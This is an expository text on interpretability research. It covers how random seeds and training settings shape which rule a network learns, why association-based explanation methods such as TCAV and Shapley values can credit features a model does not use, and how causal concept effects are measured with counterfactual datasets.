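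Both rules make `(())` true and `(()(` false. They differ on `())(`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but whose second closing bracket has no earlier opening bracket to match. The 200,000 training strings included no cases where the rules differ, and the test set contained only such cases. The researchers scored the test set by the nesting rule, so a network that follows nesting gets 100% and one that follows counting gets 0%.

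The networks had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights during training. For each of these 18 combinations, Li and colleagues trained 15 networks, using five sets of initial weights and three orders of the data. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings.

On the test strings, the networks formed three clusters. One followed the counting rule and another came close to the nesting rule. The third, with 18 networks, classified a string as true if its first bracket was an opening one. This gave about 55% accuracy because about 55% of the test strings start with a closing bracket. The first-bracket rule would be right only about 75% of the time on ordinary strings, so these networks must have used something else there. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from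 early in training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

Depth and weight decay had the largest effects on which rule a network learned. There were 90 networks of each depth.

| Layers | Networks with 0% accuracy (counting) | Networks with at least 90% (close to nesting) | Weight decay favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 61 | 0 | Counting |
| Two | 0 | 15 | Nesting |
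| Three | 5 | 13 | Counting |

All 18 first-bracket networks had one layer and no weight decay. The number of attention heads made no significant difference.

With the settings held fixed, changing the initial weights or the order of the data could often shift accuracy on the test strings by 10 points or more, and in the most extreme cases by over 90. The two changes had similar effects. Recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time, all scored above 60% on the same test, so chance affects some architectures less than others.

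Many networks in Li and colleagues' study followed a rule only partly, although the researchers conclude that following a rule is all or nothing. They counted a network as settled if its accuracy stayed at or below 20%, or at or above 80%, for nearly all of the remaining training. Only 53% of the transformers met this condition, and three followed nesting on every test string.

### Predicting the rule from attention

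Li and colleagues next asked whether they could identify a network's rule from its behaviour on ordinary strings, before running the test. They looked at how each attention head distributed its attention at the end of a string, where the network produces its answer. They called a position a violation if the closing brackets outnumbered the opening ones up to that point. In `())(()`, only the third position is a violation. They called a head *hierarchical* if, in at least 80% of the ordinary strings that contained both kinds of position, it gave every violation more attention than the other positions, or every violation less.

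None of the one-layer networks had a hierarchical head. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with such a head scored above 50% on the test strings. About a third of the networks that scored above 50% did not have one.

Depth and weight decay also help to predict the rule, so the heads might add no new information. To check, the researchers measured how often each method ranked a nesting network above a network of another kind, where guessing would be right half the time. The ranking was right 85% of the time using the heads and 95% using the training settings alone. But for networks with a combination of depth and weight decay that was missing from the data used to fit the predictor, accuracy fell to 54% using the settings and only to 73% using the heads. The heads therefore contain some information about the individual network.

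In an earlier example with BERT, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that internal features measured on ordinary MNLI examples could separate McCoy's models that relied on word overlap from those that did better on HANS.

### Signs that work against the rule they predict

A hierarchical head looks like part of the machinery for checking whether brackets nest. Li and colleagues tested this with an *ablation*, which removes or neutralises part of a model to see what changes. They made every head spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions, which erased any tracking of violations. (A later section covers such interventions in general.)

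The effect of the ablation depended on the type of head. *Violation-detecting* heads always attend more to violations. In networks with these heads, the ablation lowered accuracy on the test strings, as expected if the heads help to apply the nesting rule. *Sign-matching* heads attend to violations only if the last bracket is itself a violation, and otherwise attend to the other positions. In networks with these heads, the ablation raised accuracy. The presence of sign-matching heads therefore predicted that a network would follow nesting, even though the heads made it follow nesting less closely. Ablating one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions.

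For this comparison, the researchers sorted heads by behaviour on the test strings. When they sorted by behaviour on ordinary strings, as they had for the main predictions, ablation tended to lower accuracy for both types. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings favoured violations on the test strings. The evidence that a sign can oppose its rule is therefore clearest for heads identified on the test strings, which also predicted nesting well.

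An indicator can predict behaviour without causing it if both have a common cause, as moonlight and tides do. Here, the same training run produces both the heads and the rule. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a by-product of learning to nest, or may work properly on ordinary strings but malfunction on new ones.

They found a weaker separation between what predicts a network's behavior and what causes it in 79 networks that turned English statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" In the training examples, the first auxiliary was always the main one, so both rules fit. Networks with an attention head that attended to the main auxiliary were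 more likely to use the correct rule on new sentences, but ablating those heads changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The heads may still have been relevant, because other parts of a network may compensate for a missing one. In the bracket networks, ablation lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the test strings. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Ablating components only on familiar data can therefore miss one that matters on new data.

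### When outcomes split into two groups

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, used the same question task to study how the data affect variation between seeds. They also trained their networks to copy statements, and varied how many of these had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing" above. Without such statements, none of the 50 seeds led to the correct rule, but most networks learned it when nearly all the copied statements had such a clause.

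Mixtures of the two kinds of statement made the outcome less predictable. Some runs settled on one rule, with either 0% or 100% accuracy on new sentences, while others kept fluctuating during training. The split between 0% and 100% was clear only when Qin and colleagues excluded the unstable runs. Networks reliably settled on a rule when the copied statements had at least 50 different sentence structures. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with fewer than 5, networks memorised the structures they had been trained on.

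A network must also be large enough to learn the competing rules. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained networks of different sizes on the question task, with 80 seeds for each size. When 90% of the copied statements favoured the correct rule, three-layer networks clustered around 70% accuracy, while most six-layer networks reached 100% and some scored 0%. When results split like this, the average accuracy may not be close to that of any individual network.

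In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The smallest networks all failed. A group of successful runs appeared abruptly once networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, and the share of runs in that group then grew gradually with size. At some sizes, some runs succeeded but most failed, so a researcher who trained one network of each size could easily have overestimated the size needed.

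More training data relevant to the task can remove the split between runs. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights, randomly reset its last attention layer and its output layer, and continued training it on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 runs scored near zero on a multiple-choice test. At 10%, the runs split into two groups. One still scored near zero because it failed to answer in the required format, and the other scored at least as well as guessing. Above 20%, all the runs did about as well as guessing or better. With a model three times as large, the runs already formed a single group at 10%.

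Accuracy can exaggerate such differences because each answer is either right or wrong. But the runs still formed separate groups when the researchers measured test loss, which varies continuously. Training loss across seeds formed one smooth group, so it did not show the split.

Larger models do not always vary less between seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the word predictions of larger language models with different seeds grew more alike late in training, while those of smaller models never did. Models can still differ on an unfamiliar task. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes a test with Pythia, a family of public language models that includes ten pre-training runs differing only in seed. After the same fine-tuning on facts about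 invented people, cities and countries, the models had to combine two facts they had encountered only separately. Scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for models with 160 million weights and from 0.30 to 0.54 for those with 410 million.

The researchers then trained the internal activations of the worst smaller model to resemble those of a better sibling. Its score rose to 0.403, compared with 0.256 for a control given only regularisation at the same layer. Chance differences from pre-training therefore affected what the model later learned from identical data.

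## Why explanations based on association can name the wrong cause

An engineer who finds a likely shortcut in the training data still has to check whether the trained network relies on it. Many explanation methods for this produce a heatmap or a list of scores. Some of these scores depend partly on correlations in the data, so a feature can score high even if changing it would not affect the output.

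### A top score for a colour the network ignored

In the coloured-bar experiment described earlier, Goyal and colleagues found that their network ignored colour, even though colour matched orientation (red for horizontal, green for vertical) in 90% of the data. When they applied TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which scores a concept's importance to a class from 0 to 1, colour still scored 1.0.

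Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV. For the concept "red" and the class "horizontal", it works as follows.

1. **Collect examples.** The user gathers images that show the concept and others for comparison, usually random ones. The user then runs them all through the network and records the activations at one layer.
2. **Find a direction.** A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The direction v, perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, represents the concept.
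3. **Measure the sensitivity.** For each image of a horizontal bar, the user calculates how fast the network's score h for "horizontal" changes as the activations move in that direction, which is S = ∇h · v.
4. **Count the positive results.** The TCAV score is the share of these images for which S is above zero.

The third step is in effect a tiny intervention on the activations, but the direction of that intervention comes from the examples. Suppose a network ignores colour and the chosen layer records only orientation. If the red and green examples come from the biased dataset, a linear classifier can still tell them apart 90% of the time using orientation. Its direction for "red" is then the direction for "horizontal", and moving the activations along it raises the "horizontal" score of every image.

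TCAV can also inflate the score by counting how many images have a positive S and ignoring how large S is. If the layer records colour and the network is slightly sensitive to it, an S of 0.001 on every image gives the same TCAV score as an S of 10. Goyal and colleagues think the correlation probably made TCAV's score misleading, but they did not investigate which step was responsible.

Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and reject a concept if its scores don't differ significantly from 0.5. This removes meaningless directions, but a direction that follows a correlated feature can give consistent scores and pass the test. In one of their checks, they learned a direction from pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes, which may reflect the suits and ties that CEOs wear.

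Goyal and colleagues also varied how strongly colour and orientation were correlated. The table compares the effect of recolouring the bars (the causal concept effect, explained in the next section) with two measures that don't involve recolouring.

| Horizontal bars that are red | Vertical bars that are red | Effect of recolouring on output | Difference in average output between red and green bars | TCAV score |
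|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row, a perfect classifier that used only orientation would produce a difference of 0.20 between red and green bars, because 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green ones are horizontal. The observed difference of 0.21 is almost exactly what we would expect from this correlation between colour and orientation alone. In the last row, colour had a large effect and a TCAV score of 1.00. It had the same score in the 90% experiment, where it had no effect.

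### Two ways to leave a feature out

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a model, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the output for one input and the average output. Each feature's share is the amount it adds when it joins the team, averaged over every order in which the features could join:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

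Here n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S that excludes feature i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. A model can't run on part of an input, so someone has to fill in the missing features. There are two common ways to do this:

- **Conditional:** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The missing values come from examples that match the known features.
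- **Interventional:** v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. The missing values come from all examples, whether or not they match.

Janzing and colleagues compare the two in a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. The features are always equal, and both are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. When both are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the difference to divide between the features is 0.5.

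| Known features | Conditional v(S) | Interventional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With conditional values, x₂ adds 0.5 if it joins first, because knowing that x₂ is 1 reveals that x₁ is also 1. It adds nothing if it joins second. Its average contribution is 0.25, so it gets half the credit for an output it can't affect. With interventional values, x₂ adds nothing in either order, and x₁ gets all the credit.

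Janzing and colleagues argue that interventional values are the right choice because the question is how a program's inputs affect its output. Observing x₂ changes what we should expect x₁ to be, but setting x₂ does not.

The theory behind the popular software package SHAP uses conditional values, but these are hard to calculate, so the package approximated them with the interventional formula. Other researchers then tried to improve the package by estimating the conditional values more accurately. Janzing and colleagues consider this a mistake.

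They also tested both approaches on linear models and found that interventional values were more accurate. But they defined the correct answer as a feature's weight multiplied by its distance from its average, which is the interventional value for a linear model. The argument about causation therefore supports their position better than the experiment does.

### The objection from impossible inputs

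Computing the interventional value of x₂ requires running the model on inputs where x₂ is 1 and x₁ is 0, which never occur in the data. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that a model's behaviour on such inputs may be arbitrary because it never trained on anything like them. For handwritten digits, the calculation mixes pixels from different images into pictures that resemble no digit. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a classifier that tends to output "dog" whenever an image has many random black pixels. If the explanation method replaces missing pixels with black, its explanation for a photograph of a dog may largely reflect this tendency.

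Frye and colleagues used 10,000 artificial examples of 20 numbers each to test how much this matters. In 99% of the examples, all the numbers were close to 0 or all were close to 1. In the rest, the first five were close to 0 and the other 15 close to 1, or the reverse. A program learned to detect these outliers with 100% accuracy, so a good explanation should give the first five numbers the most credit. Interventional values failed to for about a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed far less often.

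Interventional values can also hide a model's use of sensitive information. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the entry for sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, but the interventional value of sex fell to zero. Conditional values were similar for both networks.

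Whether this is an error depends on the question being asked. If changing the entry for sex no longer changes the output, the network does not rely on that entry in the sense used here, and zero is correct. But other entries can reveal a person's sex, and the network may produce much the same disparities by relying on them. An auditor looking for discrimination would want to know this, but the interventional value of sex alone won't show it.

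Conditional values have the opposite weakness, because they can credit features that the model doesn't use. Frye and colleagues proved that as a model approaches the best possible predictor, its conditional values come to measure how well each feature predicts the label. They checked this with a model that predicted whether people had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. Its conditional values agreed with the average gain in accuracy from adding each drug, which they measured by training a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible sets of drugs. They present this property as an advantage, and it does help someone studying the data. But it also means that the conditional values for an accurate bicycle classifier would give cars credit whether or not the classifier responded to them.

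Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise. They set the known features as in an intervention, fill in the others from all examples, and then discard any combination outside a region Z of realistic inputs:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z].

This keeps strange behaviour on unrealistic inputs from affecting an explanation. But if x₁ and x₂ are equal in every input in Z, setting x₂ to 1 means x₁ must also be 1, and x₂ again gets half the credit.

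### Features that help without predicting the label

A model can also rely on a feature that has no correlation with the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so whether a reading is unusual depends on the patient's age. Age is then a *suppressor variable*, which improves a model's predictions by removing irrelevant variation from another feature.

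To put made-up numbers on this, suppose blood pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age, and the disease adds 20. A model can detect the disease perfectly by calculating

score = blood pressure − age/2 − 100,

which is 20 for patients with the disease and 0 for everyone else. A reading of 140 indicates disease in a 40-year-old but is normal for an 80-year-old. Age correlates with neither the label nor the score, but the model could not do without it.

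Entering the wrong age while holding blood pressure fixed changes the model's score, so age has a *direct effect*. But when a healthy patient gets 20 years older, blood pressure and the age correction both rise by 10, so the score stays the same and the *total effect* of age is zero. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses knowledge of how features influence one another to calculate total effects and split them into direct and indirect parts.

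Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how common explanation methods treat a suppressor when it removes only part of the noise. In their model, feature 1 contains the label plus noise, and feature 2 contains only related noise. The weights of the best linear classifier satisfy

w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁ / s₂,

where c is the correlation between the two noises and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. If the variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation is 0.8, the suppressor's weight is about as large as that of the informative feature. Most of the methods they examined gave the suppressor some credit. Permutation importance, for instance, shuffles one feature's values among the examples and measures how much worse the predictions become. Shuffling the patients' ages would clearly make the disease model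 worse.

Haufe and colleagues consider this a failure of the explanation methods. They argue that people use importance scores to draw conclusions about the data, so a feature should count as important only if it is associated with the label. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) builds this requirement into its definition of importance. But scoring age as important is correct if the score is meant to show what the model relies on. It would be wrong to conclude that age is a risk factor for the disease, or that the model discriminates by age when it only corrects for age.

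One method in Wilming and colleagues' analysis scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. It gives no credit to suppressors such as age in the disease model, whose covariance with the output is zero. But it would give credit to cars in the bicycle classifier, because they correlate with that classifier's output. The method avoids crediting suppressors because it measures association, and for the same reason it is unsuitable for finding out what a model relies on.

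### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

An engineer rarely knows in advance which shortcut to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help in this situation. Using hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as a shortcut to the training images of a single class.

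They first established by intervention which networks used the shortcut. They added the shortcut to images that a network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the shortcut's class. Networks that switched more than 85% of the time counted as relying on the shortcut, and those that switched less than 10% counted as normal.

The researchers then compared heatmaps from four methods with an ideal map that highlighted only the shortcut. The heatmaps could highlight a tag or stripes when the network relied on them, but they often highlighted a tag even when the network didn't rely on it. For the dog photographs, the simplest type of heatmap had a similarity to the ideal map of 0.71 in networks that used the tag and 0.76 in normal networks, so a highlighted tag was no evidence that the network relied on it. All four methods did poorly at revealing the blurred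 background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

TCAV detected the tag and stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, but it did not detect the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, which seems to conflict with the coloured-bar result. The results probably differ because the normal networks were trained on images without the shortcuts, so their training data contained no correlation that could mislead TCAV. Goyal and colleagues' network was trained on data with the correlation but learned not to use it, which makes it a harder test.

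A heatmap cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared heatmaps of ordinary images between normal networks and networks that relied on a shortcut, and concluded that the heatmaps would not reliably alert an engineer to the shortcut. For hand X-rays, three of the four methods produced maps that were only weakly similar across the two kinds of network (0.35 to 0.39). But an engineer with a single network has no normal one to compare it with, and a difference between maps would not identify the tag as its cause.

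The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier. Ratings ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants learned beforehand that the classifier might use a shortcut. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning |
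|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the participants who had been warned and saw TCAV scores clearly rejected the networks that used a shortcut. These explanations were therefore more useful for checking a suspected shortcut than for discovering one.

### Do explanations follow predictions?

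In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023) treated training settings, such as the choice of optimiser, as experimental treatments. They compared how much each setting changed a network's prediction for an image with how much it changed the heatmap. They used an existing collection of 30,000 small image classifiers whose settings other researchers had drawn at random. All the networks had the same architecture and random seed, so the study does not cover the variation between seeds described in the previous section.

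The benchmark was an artificial "explanation" that copied the prediction, so its changes matched the prediction's perfectly. For four real heatmap methods, the match was much weaker. Two of them, plain gradients and integrated gradients, matched the predictions better in more accurate networks, but the correlation was still only moderate.

Settings can affect a heatmap by changing the predicted class, which the heatmap explains, or in other ways. To separate the two routes, Karimi and colleagues shuffled the predictions among the networks and recalculated the heatmaps. For two methods, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, most of the settings' influence did not go through the prediction. All the methods fell further short of the benchmark as the networks became more accurate.

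Karimi and colleagues take this as a warning that heatmaps reflect factors other than the prediction. But some of this influence may be desirable. If two networks make the same prediction using different features, good explanations of them should differ, but the benchmark would be the same for both. The study shows that heatmaps can change when the prediction does not, but not how often such a change reflects a difference in what the network relies on.

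### What observation alone can establish

Sometimes an auditor has only a set of images and a model's outputs for them, and can't run the model on edited images. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) shows that this data can be enough to rule out some causes. The paper uses *causal discovery*, which infers possible causal diagrams from the correlations among several variables. Here the variables are the model's output and features that people have labelled in each image.

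One study used simulated images containing horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and triangles. Circles and horizontal bars each made a triangle more likely to appear. The researchers built a classifier whose output depended only on the two kinds of bar, then left horizontal bars off the list of features, as an auditor might do by mistake. Triangles still correlated with the output, because horizontal bars affected both the triangles and the output.

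The circles make it possible to tell that the triangles have no effect. If triangles changed the output, circles would also correlate with the output, because images with circles contain more triangles. They don't, so the triangles are not a cause. The output can't have put triangles in the images either, so something missing from the list must influence both. The researchers' algorithm, FCI, reached this conclusion by testing which variables are independent of one another, both overall and when others are held fixed. It gives three main results for a feature that remains linked to the output:

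- **Feature → output:** the feature is a cause of the output.
- **Feature ↔ output:** the feature is not a cause, and something unmeasured influences both.
- **Feature ∘→ output:** the feature may be a cause, but the data can't rule out an unmeasured influence on both.

In the simulation, FCI correctly classified vertical bars as a possible cause and triangles as a non-cause.

These conclusions depend on several assumptions. The output must not cause any of the features, which is safe to assume for a model that only takes finished images as input. No feature may completely determine another. The data must also satisfy *faithfulness*, which means that variables are independent only when the causal diagram implies it, not because effects happen to cancel out. The two-coin model from the first section violates faithfulness because each coin affects the output but neither correlates with it,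 and age in the disease model violates it too.

The method allows for unmeasured features, which many others do not. Janzing and colleagues' argument for interventional Shapley values concerns the actual inputs to a program, such as pixels or entries in a table. Sani and colleagues give an example of calculating these values for named features and leaving out a relevant one, which can give a value of zero to a feature that affects the output.

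Sani and colleagues also applied FCI to a network that sorted photographs of birds into nine groups with 87% accuracy. They repeated the analysis on 50 resampled versions of the data and recorded how often FCI marked each of 26 features as a definite or possible cause. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape appeared most often, while wing colour did not seem to matter. A heatmap could not have separated wing shape from wing colour, because both occupy the same pixels. But the frequencies combine definite causes with possible ones, so a high frequency may only mean that FCI repeatedly failed to rule a feature out.

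For a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays, the most consistent results were collapsed lung tissue, fluid around the lungs and infiltration (abnormal material in the lung tissue). These are medically plausible, but the researchers had chosen comparison images whose radiology reports listed no findings. Every finding on their list therefore occurred only in the pneumonia group and correlated strongly with the label, regardless of what the network learned.

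## Measuring causes by changing the input

An engineer who can run a network on edited inputs can measure what causes its outputs instead of inferring causes from correlations. The hard parts are producing the edited inputs and deciding how to summarise the changes in the output.

### The causal concept effect

The usual measure comes from Goyal and colleagues. For a classifier f and a feature C that is either present (1) or absent (0), the *causal concept effect* is

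CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)],

where I is an image and E is the average over images. Medical researchers call the same quantity the average treatment effect, with a drug in place of the feature and the patient's health in place of the output. For the classifier that only finds bicycles, both averages are 50%, so the effect of cars is zero. If a feature has more than two values, as colour does, the effect belongs to a particular change, such as red to green.

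The effect also depends on how the images are made. One could carry out do(C = 1) by pasting the same parked car into the corner of every photograph, or by having a car drive into each scene before the photographer takes the picture. A classifier may respond differently to the two, so Goyal and colleagues define the effect relative to a particular process for making images. An effect measured with pasted cars may not hold for cars in ordinary street scenes.

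### Three ways to obtain the changed inputs

Researchers can change an input in three ways. They can construct the data themselves, as with the coloured bars, where a program redraws each bar in the other colour. This gives exact answers, but only for inputs simple enough to construct. They can capture new data, for instance by photographing an object again from another angle, but this takes a lot of work, and some changes are impossible to stage. They can also have a generative model edit existing inputs. This method is the most widely applicable, but the quality of the edits depends on the model.

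To test how well generated edits work, Goyal and colleagues used a *conditional variational autoencoder*. It has two parts. An encoder compresses a picture into a short code, and a decoder turns a code back into a picture. Both parts also receive the picture's class and the value of the feature. A user can therefore keep the code and the class, switch the feature and ask the decoder for a new picture. The researchers estimated the effect in two ways:

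- **Decoder only:** draw a random code, generate one picture with the feature and one without, and subtract the classifier's outputs. Repeat for many codes and take the average.
- **Encoder and decoder:** encode a real picture, decode it with the feature switched, and compare the classifier's output for the real picture with its output for the generated one. This version also works for a single picture, or for a chosen set such as the classifier's mistakes.

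They compared both estimates with the true effect in data they had constructed. In one dataset, they pasted a cut-out object onto photographs of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and in the same place, and trained networks to tell the two kinds of room apart. They chose these rooms because the two are easy to confuse. With rooms that were easier to distinguish, the networks ignored the object and the true effect was zero.

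| Bathrooms with the object | Showers with the object | True effect | Decoder only | Encoder and decoder | Observed difference in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

The last column compares unedited photographs with and without the object, and it overstates the effect in every row. The decoder-only estimate, which compares two generated pictures, is never off by more than 0.07. The other estimate compares a real picture with a generated one, so anything the decoder fails to reproduce can distort the result. It falls to about half the true effect when the correlation is strong.

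The encoder-and-decoder method did better on handwritten digits whose colour correlated with the digit. With the strongest correlation, the two estimates of colour's effect were 0.097 and 0.099, close to the true effect of 0.094, while the observed difference was 0.154. The deep network in this experiment responded more to colour than simpler networks trained on the same digits did.

Goyal and colleagues had no true effect to compare against for photographs of celebrities, so they used StarGAN, another image generator, as the reference. They trained networks to classify faces as male or female from sets in which blonde hair was much more common among the women. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men were blonde, StarGAN's edits gave an effect of 0.52, and the autoencoder gave 0.59 and 0.51. This is weaker evidence, because both generators could make the same mistakes.

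When the true effect is unknown, Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks on the estimator. The first is to switch the label, for instance by turning a 3 into a 7, which should have a large effect on any reasonably accurate classifier. The second is to add a meaningless feature to half of the images at random, which should have no effect. In the digit data, the meaningless feature had an estimated effect of 0.003. An estimator that fails either check is probably badly wrong, but one that passes both may still be wrong about the feature of interest.

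### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

Changing one aspect of a restaurant review is harder than pasting an object into a picture of a bathroom. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022) paid people to do the rewriting. They took 2,299 reviews from the booking website OpenTable and asked workers to change what each said about one aspect of the meal (food, service, ambience or noise) and nothing else. The new version had to be positive or negative about that aspect, or leave it out. If a review praised the lobster but complained about the waiter, one worker might make the lobster terrible and another might remove any mention of it.

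The originals and the edits together came to 15,089 texts. Five people judged each aspect of every text, and five gave the text an overall rating from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the worker had made the intended change.

Two versions of a review that differ in one aspect form a counterfactual pair. The *individual causal concept effect* is the difference between a model's outputs for the two,

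ICaCE = f(x′) − f(x),

and averaging it over many pairs estimates the causal concept effect. Because people also rated the texts, Abraham and colleagues could compare the effect on the model with the effect on human readers. The table shows what happened when an aspect went from negative to positive. The model is a version of BERT fine-tuned to predict the star rating.

| Aspect | Change in people's rating (stars) | Change in BERT's rating (stars) |
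|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambience | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The aspects are in the same order in both columns, but BERT responded about 45% more strongly to service than people did, and 37% more strongly to ambience. Abraham and colleagues regard the columns as well aligned. However, BERT gave these two aspects too much weight by Eisenstein's standard, which compares the change in the output with the change in the correct label.

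The dataset's main purpose was to test explanation methods. Each method had to predict how BERT's output would change when an aspect changed, without seeing the rewritten review. The researchers scored the direction of the predicted change, its size, and both together.

A simple baseline did best overall. To predict how a review that praised both the food and the service would be scored if it criticized the food instead, the baseline used a different customer's review that criticized the food and praised the service, and took the difference between BERT's outputs for the two reviews. TCAV and most of the other published methods did worse. One method, which removes a concept from the model's internal activations, tied with the baseline at predicting the direction of the effect.

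However, the comparison was uneven. The baseline was given the change to predict and another model's estimates of how the review rated each aspect. TCAV had neither, so it could not distinguish changing a review to say the food was bad from removing any mention of the food. TCAV's poor result shows that it is a bad substitute for an intervention, but part of the gap comes from this difference in information.

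### Texts from a known causal model

A worker who rewrites a review has to guess what the same customer would have written after a worse meal, and nobody can check the guess. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by generating the texts from a causal model they wrote. One of their three datasets contains personal statements by job applicants.

1. **Draw the applicant's features.** Equations with random noise determine gender, education, work experience and so on. Gender influences education and experience, which in turn influence the applicant's quality.
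2. **Write the text.** GPT-4o receives the features, an invented persona and an outline taken from a real statement. The researchers turn off its randomness, so the same instructions give the same text.
3. **Change one feature.** The noise, persona and outline stay the same. The equations recalculate every feature that depends on the changed one, and GPT-4o writes the statement again.

The answer is exact for this artificial world, but it is the total effect of gender, so it doesn't measure how much the model relies on gender itself. Changing gender may also change education and experience, so a model that ignored gender but used education would still show an effect of gender.

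Toker and colleagues used the datasets to test explanation methods on five models. On average, the best method put two changes in the right order of importance 74% of the time. This method, like the baseline in the restaurant study, looked for a similar existing text. It judged similarity by the activations of a network trained on the same task. Asking a language model to write the edited text gave the right order only 49% of the time.

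An earlier study by Gat and colleagues found the opposite on the restaurant reviews, where edits by a language model beat matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating how people edit short texts, which helps only if human edits are the standard. Matching also had an advantage in the new test, because the texts it retrieved came from the same artificial process that produced the correct answers.

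Researchers can also use the datasets to measure how strongly each model responds to a feature. In one task, the models predicted the risk of violence at work from simulated interviews with nurses. Changing a nurse's gender shifted the probabilities of a fine-tuned DeBERTa model by a total of 1.19, close to the 1.27 built into the data. The shift was 0.59 for GPT-4o and 0.23 for Llama 3.1, neither of which had trained on these data. Toker and colleagues think later training may have made these two models less sensitive to demographic features. But GPT-4o responded more to race in the same interviews than any of the other four models did.

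### When opposite effects cancel out

As the opening section noted, an average effect of zero can hide opposite effects on individual inputs. Suppose that inserting "not" into a favourable review lowers a sentiment model's score by 0.8, and inserting it into an unfavourable one raises the score by 0.8. If half of the reviews are favourable, the average effect is zero. If 70% are favourable, the average is

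0.7 × (−0.8) + 0.3 × 0.8 = −0.32,

which describes none of the reviews and depends on which ones the researcher happened to collect.

Abraham and colleagues also define an "absolute" causal concept effect, but it has the same problem. It averages over the inputs before removing the minus sign, so the balanced reviews still give zero. Removing the sign from each individual effect before averaging gives 0.8, but then random errors no longer cancel. If a model ignores a feature but imperfect edits push its output up or down by 0.05 at random, the ordinary average will be close to zero and the average size of the effects will be 0.05. Looking at the whole distribution of individual effects, or at separate averages for favourable and unfavourable reviews, avoids both problems.

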